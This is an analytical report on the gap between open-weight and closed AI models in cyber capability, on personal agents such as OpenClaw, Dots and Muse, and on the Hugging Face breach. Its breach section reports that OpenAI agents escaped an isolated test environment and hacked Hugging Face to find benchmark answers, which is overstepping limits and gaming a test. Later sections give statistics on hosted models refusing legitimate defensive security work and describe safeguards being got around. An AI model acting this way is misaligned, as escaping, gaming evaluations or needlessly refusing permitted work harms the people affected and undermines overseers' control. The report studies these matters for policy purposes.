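Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and concluded that both models are strong at building complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, wrote that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in these tests. AISI had warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump Mythos made in April. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos,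 GLM-5.3 had repeated at least part of that jump. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but the other tests gave similar results.

### Why measures of lag disagree

To calculate a lag, a researcher finds the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score and counts the time between them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts from the day the weights became public and includes only closed models that the public could use. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed and no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro.

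Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR. The closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the open ones could, and their limit doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is the time the closed models took to grow by that factor:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

In Mozilla's data, the open-weight models' limit doubled faster, every 3.9 months, so the lag would shrink if both trends continued.

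Epoch AI has measured cyber ability separately. Lee and Barry (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index in October.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
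| Task length, Mozilla, September 2026 | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| General ability, CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cyber, CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Cyber, AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, Raschka, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| General ability, Raschka, at release | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

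CAISI's results suggest that open-weight models lag less in cyber than in general, while Epoch AI's suggest the opposite. The two organisations used different benchmarks and mostly different models, so neither pattern is well established. The cyber lag Epoch found is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comparison. If GLM-5.3 had fully matched Mythos Preview, it would have been only about four months behind when Z.ai announced it. GLM-5.3 may come closer to Mythos Preview at writing exploits than at the wider range of skills in the index.

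A gap in points can also give a different impression from a lag in months. Epoch AI's four-month lag in May corresponded to an average gap of 8 points, but at 14 points a year, the best closed models would take nearly seven months to gain that much. The two measures differ partly because progress comes in jumps. If a company releases a much better closed model tomorrow, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag grows by only a day.

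A model's country of origin matters as well as its openness, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. But Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was further behind than its Chinese rival, so American origin doesn't remove the lag.

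All of these measures start from models that companies have announced or released. A developer may have had a stronger model privately for months, in which case the lag between open weights and the best existing model would be longer than any published estimate.

### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

A lag in benchmark scores does not show what an attacker could do with the trailing model. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the practical task of turning public security fixes into working exploits. Browser makers often publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, and that code can reveal the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out.

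Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, $1,000 would buy about 2.2 billion tokens, or 22 full runs on the cyber range. An open-weight model and a large budget together produced something that until recently required a rare expert or a restricted model.

GLM-5.3 could succeed against all six versions without being able to exploit every flaw, because a browser update may contain many fixes and an attacker needs only one useful starting point. If a model had a one-in-ten chance of exploiting each fix, and each version offered 20 suitable fixes, it would succeed against about 88% of versions. In Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, Mythos Preview had to work on particular patches, so the two success rates are not comparable.

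The $1,000 also excludes most of the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but few such attackers could afford that preparation or build the environment. Someone who got a working setup from another person would need only the $1,000.

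GLM-5.3 did not compromise Google Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on the attempt. They think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They mention early benchmark results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro could be better at this work.

### What defenders gain from a lag

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Project Glasswing applied this idea months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

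Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the delay mattered so much. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reviews his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected such a release to accelerate cyber incidents, not to create a new kind of danger. He used GLM-5.3 as a test case because its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He contrasted this with warnings from April, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's, that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

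Lambert also argues that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use Epoch AI's Firefox result, an attacker would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it. This is a good reason not to convert benchmark scores directly into expected harm, though criminals already know how to attract visitors to a malicious page.

The low level of visible harm in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence. Victims may take months to discover an intrusion, and an attacker who runs open weights privately leaves no record with the model's developer. Defenders had also spent months using Mythos to fix flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. Little harm in September could therefore mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the preparation worked. It cannot show what would have happened if a similar model had been released in April, when defenders had hardly begun.

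Lambert became nervous about his argument after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, though he largely stood by it. He said he should have been clearer about what "fine" meant. He now expects the software industry to face an expensive and difficult change in how it works. The disclosures don't settle the dispute, because a rise in reported vulnerabilities may come from defenders finding more of them before attackers do.

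The Firefox test suggests that preparation time protects some software better than others. Flaws that defenders found and fixed during the lag are gone from updated browsers. But every later fix can expose a new flaw for a few days, and an open-weight model can now exploit some of these flaws in less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until the update is ready and sending updates out faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly. Many office and industrial devices rarely receive updates, so their owners gain little from a lag of four or seven months unless they use the time to replace or disconnect the devices.

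## OpenClaw and hosted personal agents

Each run on AISI's cyber range starts from nothing and ends when the agent finishes or uses up its tokens. A personal agent is meant to run for weeks, with access to its owner's messages, files and accounts. OpenClaw, a free program that spread in early 2026, let anyone run one. Meta and OpenAI launched hosted agents, Muse and Dots, that September.

### How an agent remembers

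Something the agent found out on Monday is available on Thursday only if the scaffold saved it and puts it back into the prompt.

OpenClaw is a convenient example because its memory consists of ordinary text files on the owner's disk. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* promises "no hidden state", so an owner can open the files and read or correct everything the agent has stored. The main ones are:

- `MEMORY.md`, which holds lasting facts, preferences and decisions. The scaffold loads it at the start of every session.
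- A dated file for each day, with observations and progress. The notes for today and yesterday load when the owner starts a new conversation.
- `USER.md`, an optional file for the owner's preferences and relationships.

The agent has to search for older daily notes when it needs them, either by keyword or with an index that matches meaning, like the dense retrievers in web search. CoClaw's *Memory system* describes a separate project that ranks its notes by the words they share with the user's message, by an importance weight and by how recent they are, and marks down notes that have gone unused for a while. By default, the selected notes can fill up to a fifth of the context window, or 40,000 tokens for a model with a 200,000-token window.

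OpenClaw prompts the model to write down anything worth keeping shortly before it has to summarise a long conversation, when

tokens in the conversation > context window − reserve − margin

With a window of 200,000 tokens, a reserve of 20,000 and a margin of 4,000, the prompt comes when the session reaches 176,000 tokens. Later, a background process called "dreaming" condenses useful material from the daily notes into `MEMORY.md`, according to OpenClaw's documentation. OpenAI also uses "dreaming" for the process that builds ChatGPT's memory from past chats.

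### A plant sale that takes two weeks to arrange

Suppose a gardening club asks an agent to find a hall for its plant sale. On Monday the organiser mentions that one member uses a wheelchair and that the club can spend £150. The agent emails three halls. It then saves the budget and the need for step-free access in a long-term file, and lists the halls it has contacted in a daily file.

On Thursday one hall offers an upstairs room for £120. The agent has the long-term file in its prompt, so it can ask whether the building has a lift. An agent without memory might accept the room because it is cheap. A week later the organiser asks why the club turned down the second hall, and the agent searches the older notes.

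Memory also reduces the amount of computing an agent needs. If each day's work produced 60,000 tokens, the full record would reach 600,000 tokens after ten days, which is too long for many models and would take a lot of computing to reread at every step. The agent could instead read a long-term file of 2,000 tokens and two daily notes of 1,500 tokens each, for a total of 5,000.

Notes can also mislead an agent. If the club moves the sale from 13 June to 20 June and the agent saves the new date without deleting the old one, a later search may find either. Favouring recent notes would help with the date, but the search could then miss the wheelchair requirement from the first day. OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists stale and incorrect memories among the reasons for rebuilding ChatGPT's memory system. An agent given a copy of the files would still need the judgement to keep them accurate.

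### Where OpenClaw came from

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, so the project became Moltbot and then, at the end of January, OpenClaw. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project stayed open source.

OpenClaw's central program, called the gateway, runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a rented server. It connects a model to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so the owner can message the agent from those apps. The agent can run commands, edit files and operate a browser. A timer called the "heartbeat" prompts the agent at intervals, so it can check on a job even when nobody has written to it. People share skill files for the agent through a public marketplace.

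OpenClaw works with paid closed models and with open-weight models, including those running on the owner's machine. Its memory is stored as text, so an owner whose provider closes their account could connect another model and continue from the same notes.

### OpenClaw, Dots and Muse compared

| | OpenClaw | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2025, as Clawdbot | 29 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
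| Model | Owner's choice, open or closed | GPT-6 Astra at launch | Meta's choice |
| Where it runs | Owner's computer or a rented server | OpenAI's cloud, with access to one of the user's Macs at a time | A virtual machine for each user |
| Memory | Text files the owner can edit | On OpenAI's servers | In the user's virtual machine |
| How users reach it | WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and others | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams, and texting in the US | Its own app and WhatsApp |
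| Other services | Connectors and skills, with the owner's logins | More than 4,000 apps and a browser | A browser, online forms and phone calls |
| Purchases | Through accounts the owner connects | Wallet, with the user's approval | Buys on the user's behalf |

The details about Dots come mainly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Those about Muse come from Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), which mentions the phone calls to customer service.

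Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls Muse the "World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". OpenClaw was about ten months older, but its owners had to install and maintain it themselves, which limited who could use it. Muse reached far more people. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half.

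### Which features the open project had first

OpenClaw was the first to combine these features, but hosted products already had most of them. ChatGPT gained a memory in February 2024. In 2025 OpenAI extended it to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's memory can now reference all past conversations*. By July 2025, ChatGPT agent had a browser, a terminal and access to users' accounts.

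Hosted assistants had even begun acting unprompted before OpenClaw. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Pulse, which prepared regular updates from a user's chats and connected apps (Axios, *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you*, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* presented it as a first step towards an assistant that works when the user isn't asking. Pulse did research and made suggestions but did not carry out long jobs.

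OpenClaw put these parts into one agent that ran all the time, kept its own notes and answered in ordinary chat apps. By 12 January 2026, it was already saving notes before shortening a conversation. Muse offered a similar combination eight months later, in September, and users could reach it through WhatsApp, among other ways. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post for Dots, lists text messages alongside Slack and Teams, but OpenAI only began rolling out texting on 28 October, as a beta for Pro subscribers in the US.

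Most of the other evidence on scaffolds concerns outsiders catching up with a product. Here, a small open project had a working personal agent before two of the largest AI companies sold one, so public software can't be assumed to lag behind hosted products in this part of the system layer.

### What still depends on a company

Anyone can rent a server that stays on overnight, so hosted products have no special advantage there. OpenAI now also sells software for running agents. In September OpenAI (2026) opened a test version of an Agents API, which manages long sessions, shortens the context and recovers from failures. Customers can supply their own sandbox, but using the API makes them depend on OpenAI again.

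Partnerships are harder to copy. Dots send texts through Linq, a messaging company whose systems OpenAI says it tested extensively for security weaknesses. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Plus subscribers in the US can approve purchases through OpenAI's Wallet, and that Dots can sign in to websites with a password manager. ChatGPT's separate finance feature gets credit reports from Experian. Meta owns WhatsApp, so it can officially offer its agent there, while someone who connects OpenClaw to WhatsApp relies on an account that Meta can close.

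Without a partnership, an open agent can often still use a website through the owner's browser and passwords. This is less reliable, because the website may require a code from a phone or block automated visitors. The accounts are still harder to obtain than the agent, since a download can't include a bank account in a verified name or a mailbox with ten years of correspondence.

An agent that runs continuously also uses computing when it has little to do. If it wakes every half hour and reads a 10,000-token prompt, it reads 480,000 tokens a day. That would cost about $0.67 at the price Z.ai charged for GLM-5.1, or $3.84 with Claude Fable 5.2, before the agent has done any work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots initially went only to Pro subscribers partly because Dots need so much computing. When OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, it credited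 more efficient models. The demand for computing is a much smaller problem for an individual running one agent than for a company running millions.

### A feature that exists may still work badly

Early users of Dots found faults in it even though it ran on one of the strongest models available. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes a Dot that noticed a clash between a rescheduled flight and an unread meeting request, but also dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often failed to connect to the browser. Shipper advised most readers to wait a week or two. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, was happier, but reported that each user could have only one Dot, with a single conversation that grew long and could not be searched. Voorhees moved large projects into separate threads and had the Dot manage them.

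Some of these problems are ordinary software bugs, which a better model would not fix. Others, such as confusion about which computer to work on, may be worse with a weaker model. These are two people's impressions over a few days, and neither person tried another model in the same software.

For open-weight models, the closest evidence comes from other scaffolds, and it is mixed. GLM-5.1 sustained long investigations in IronCurtain with the help of a written journal. The DeepSeek model in Unit 42's case, running in a free framework similar to OpenClaw, also kept working without guidance, but it exposed its owner's files. A recent open-weight model can probably run a personal agent, though with more mistakes than GPT-6 Astra would make. This is a guess based on related tasks.

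OpenClaw's plain files would make a direct test easy to design. A researcher could write notes covering two fictional weeks, include some outdated facts, and give identical copies to an open and a closed model. Both models would then continue the same jobs for another week. The researcher would count the tasks each model finished, the old instructions it forgot and the actions it took without permission. A second run with memory switched off would show how much of each model's result came from the notes.

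### Sustained fraud and long intrusions

Some frauds take weeks because the victim has to come to trust a stranger. The fraudster must remember what they have told each victim, which limits how many people they can deceive at once. An agent's notes could remove much of that limit, just as they help a salesperson with hundreds of clients. This is an inference from how memory works, since the documentation and reviews of OpenClaw, Dots and Muse describe scheduling, shopping and office work, and give no figures for deception.

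Even if the inference is right, memory may not be the limiting factor. A spreadsheet of victims and a fresh prompt for each message would do much the same job as `MEMORY.md`. An always-on agent adds convenience and speed, which matter most to someone running many conversations with little help.

The hosted products make this kind of fraud harder in ways that OpenClaw doesn't have to. A Dot can text only its owner, so it can't approach strangers by text. It asks for approval before sensitive actions, and ChatGPT's cloud browser pauses when it needs confirmation, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI can also see weeks of activity in one place, including stages that would look innocent on their own. OpenClaw's owner can remove the approval steps and avoid the provider's oversight by running open weights privately.

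Other companies still see parts of the fraud. Messages pass through phone networks and chat apps, and the money passes through a bank or an exchange. Each of these companies can close a fraudster's account, so the supply of accounts may limit the fraud before the number of conversations the agent can hold does.

There is better evidence that stored notes are useful in long intrusions, though nobody in these cases measured their contribution separately. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign built a framework that tracked Claude's progress months before OpenClaw became popular. Attackers who could build such a framework gained little from a free personal agent. The agent may be more useful to less skilled attackers, such as the FortiGate attacker, who tended to move on when a plan failed. An agent that recorded what it had tried might persist for longer, but the model's hacking skill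 would still limit it.

The notes an agent keeps for later work put the attacker at risk too, because anyone who gets hold of the disk can read a detailed account of that work. The exposed Hermes Agent folder showed this.

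## The Hugging Face breach and the work hosted models refuse

The limits that make a Dot less useful to a fraudster can also hinder legitimate users. In July 2026, hosted models refused much of the work Hugging Face was doing to investigate a break-in, so it turned to open weights.

### An accidental attack

The intruders were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit writing, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Without being told to, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers. An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part. To measure the full extent of the models' abilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and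 left off the filters it uses in its products.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July, based on Hugging Face's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models it hosts. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to link the company's agents to the break-in the next day, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

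According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

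Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face does not report how accurate GLM-5.2 was or compare it with an unrestricted closed model. The strongest models available to Hugging Face would not do this work, so it needed one that would and that was good enough for the job.

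### What a flagged user gets

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), if a classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted for a small group of approved organisations, so two customers can use the same weights and get very different help with hacking. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers kept passing requests to Opus 4.8.

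For a would-be attacker, the hosted product's advantage over open weights with public tools therefore depends on what the provider delivers to that user, which may be less than the model can do. By CAISI's exploit-writing scores, an approved user of Mythos Preview would lead someone with GLM-5.2 by about 36 points, and a Fable user whose requests went to Opus 4.8 would lead by about 17. The second figure is probably too high, since CAISI tested Opus 4.8 with its provider's filters off. If Opus also refuses the requests, as it often did for Hugging Face, the person with the open weights is ahead.

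Monitoring and account bans limit how long someone can keep working with a hosted model, which reduces what they can do with it in a way benchmark scores don't measure. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

The system layer can also restrain the model itself. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. People who run open weights in a bare scaffold lack that restraint unless they build something similar.

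A hosted model may also refuse work that an openly released model can do. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Kimi could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Blocking those requests would therefore barely have hindered an attacker. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

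### How often safeguards block legitimate work

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin catches more disguised attacks, and it let the company release the model's other abilities sooner.

At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security or biology. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one, the overall rate would still be only 3%.

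Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, and biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier is right about what it lets through, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary, such as those for people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Fable still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic says it is not yet usable for professional biology research.

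The best published count of cybersecurity refusals uses old models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of these requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%.

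| Defensive task | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's settings | 43.8 |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3 |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7 |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9 |
| Analysing logs | 0 |

Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as refusal and identified refusals by matching text patterns, so the exact rates are uncertain. All three models date from 2024, before providers added the stricter classifiers of 2026. The zero refusal rate for log analysis is a poor guide to Hugging Face's experience, because Hugging Face's logs were full of attack commands.

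Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). They may have added this claim to requests that already sounded risky, although a follow-up test suggested that the claim itself contributed. A model cannot check the claim, and attackers make it too. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can refuse harmless defensive work and still answer malicious requests whose purpose is hidden.

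Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, had a similar experience with newer models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes how Ng's team reviewed the security of OpenWorker, a free agent it had just released. The team tried Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Codex mapped possible lines of attack but refused to go further, while Claude Code tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, running in OpenWorker.

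Ng promotes open models, had an open scaffold to publicise, and does not say how many flaws either set of models found. If the team had accepted the switch to the weaker Claude model, that model might have done the review at least as well as GLM-5.2. But the account does show that open releases can now replace both the weights and the scaffold of a hosted product. The team used them for work on its own code that two leading products would not finish.

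Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to allow work like Hugging Face's. In a list of what they cover, Anthropic classes log analysis, incident response and taking apart malicious software as benign. It expects to block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals also do every day, until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

### Access for approved users

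Both companies now give vetted users some of the abilities they withhold from others. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan to verify many defenders with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Anthropic has since started a separate programme for life scientists, with looser biology safeguards.

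In August OpenAI divided access for defenders into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the first, Daybreak Blue, as giving approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters on OpenAI's servers. The second, Daybreak Red, adds models trained for security work that are less likely to refuse. OpenAI tested how often each option responded to advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login.

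| Access | Model | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5 |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3 |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0 |

Removing the filters added only half a percentage point, so almost all the remaining refusals came from Sol's training. Only OpenAI can train Sol not to refuse these requests, and it did so, along with other training, to make GPT-5.6-Cyber.

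OpenAI chose requests near the limit of what it allows, so the table is weak evidence about everyday defence, where removing the filters may help much more. The table also measures whether a model responds, not whether it succeeds. Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench's standard setting, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym. Part of what Red access offers is a model that will do the work, rather than one that is much more skilled.

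Approval places demands on users. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal declarations, and from September individual users needed a hardware security key. These checks matter because an attacker who stole a Daybreak account would gain access to what OpenAI withholds from the public product. The checks also take time, and OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to the programme only after the attack.

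### Whether the limits hold back attackers or defenders

Critics of these limits argue that they mostly burden defenders, who have to work with attack material, often under time pressure and with tools their employer has approved, while attackers can use any tool they like. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, points out that attackers don't need to strip the safeguards from a model because they can pick one that doesn't refuse them. An approval process that takes days is also too slow to help during an attack. Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need tools close to the best available within hours or even minutes of an attack.

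*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones "handle without issue". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, added that a company under attack can't risk having its account flagged. Delangue's business depends on open models, but many defenders with no such interest were also facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

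Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued for the limits on hosted models the day after OpenAI's announcement, on the grounds that no open-weight model could yet do what the best closed ones could. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability, and access programmes and product safeguards kept that ability from most people. Epoch AI thought the strongest models had probably helped mainly defenders so far, because many more serious vulnerabilities were being disclosed and fixed. It expected many more attacks as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if everyone had the same ability.

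The incident supports this view more than the critics acknowledge. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it thought the attacker might have been using unrestricted open weights. The attack actually came from closed models that their own developer was running with reduced safeguards, and it showed what such models can do in that state. Other attackers don't always choose open weights either. The espionage and FortiGate attackers used Claude, and American safeguards seem to have driven Unit 42's attacker to DeepSeek, whose attempts failed. A stronger model might also have failed, but the limits are meant to push attackers towards weaker models.

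The two sides are partly talking about different work. Refusing to analyse Hugging Face's logs protected almost nobody, because an attacker gains little from such an analysis and GLM-5.2 could do it anyway. Hosted models hinder attackers a great deal by refusing to write exploit chains that no open-weight model can write, at least until open-weight models catch up. When GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on some exploit tasks that August, refusing those tasks began to hinder attackers less, while it hindered defenders as much as before.

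Anthropic already applies this reasoning to one kind of request, finding vulnerabilities. It aims to stop Fable from finding those that other widely available models can't find, and to allow most searches for those they can. The safety margin makes the actual restriction broader than this. To keep the restriction up to date, Anthropic would have to retest open-weight models in good public scaffolds after every major release.

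Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable open-weight model and have it ready on their own computers before an attack. This is easier for Hugging Face, which has AI engineers and suitable hardware, than for a small company, which may have to depend on a provider's approval.
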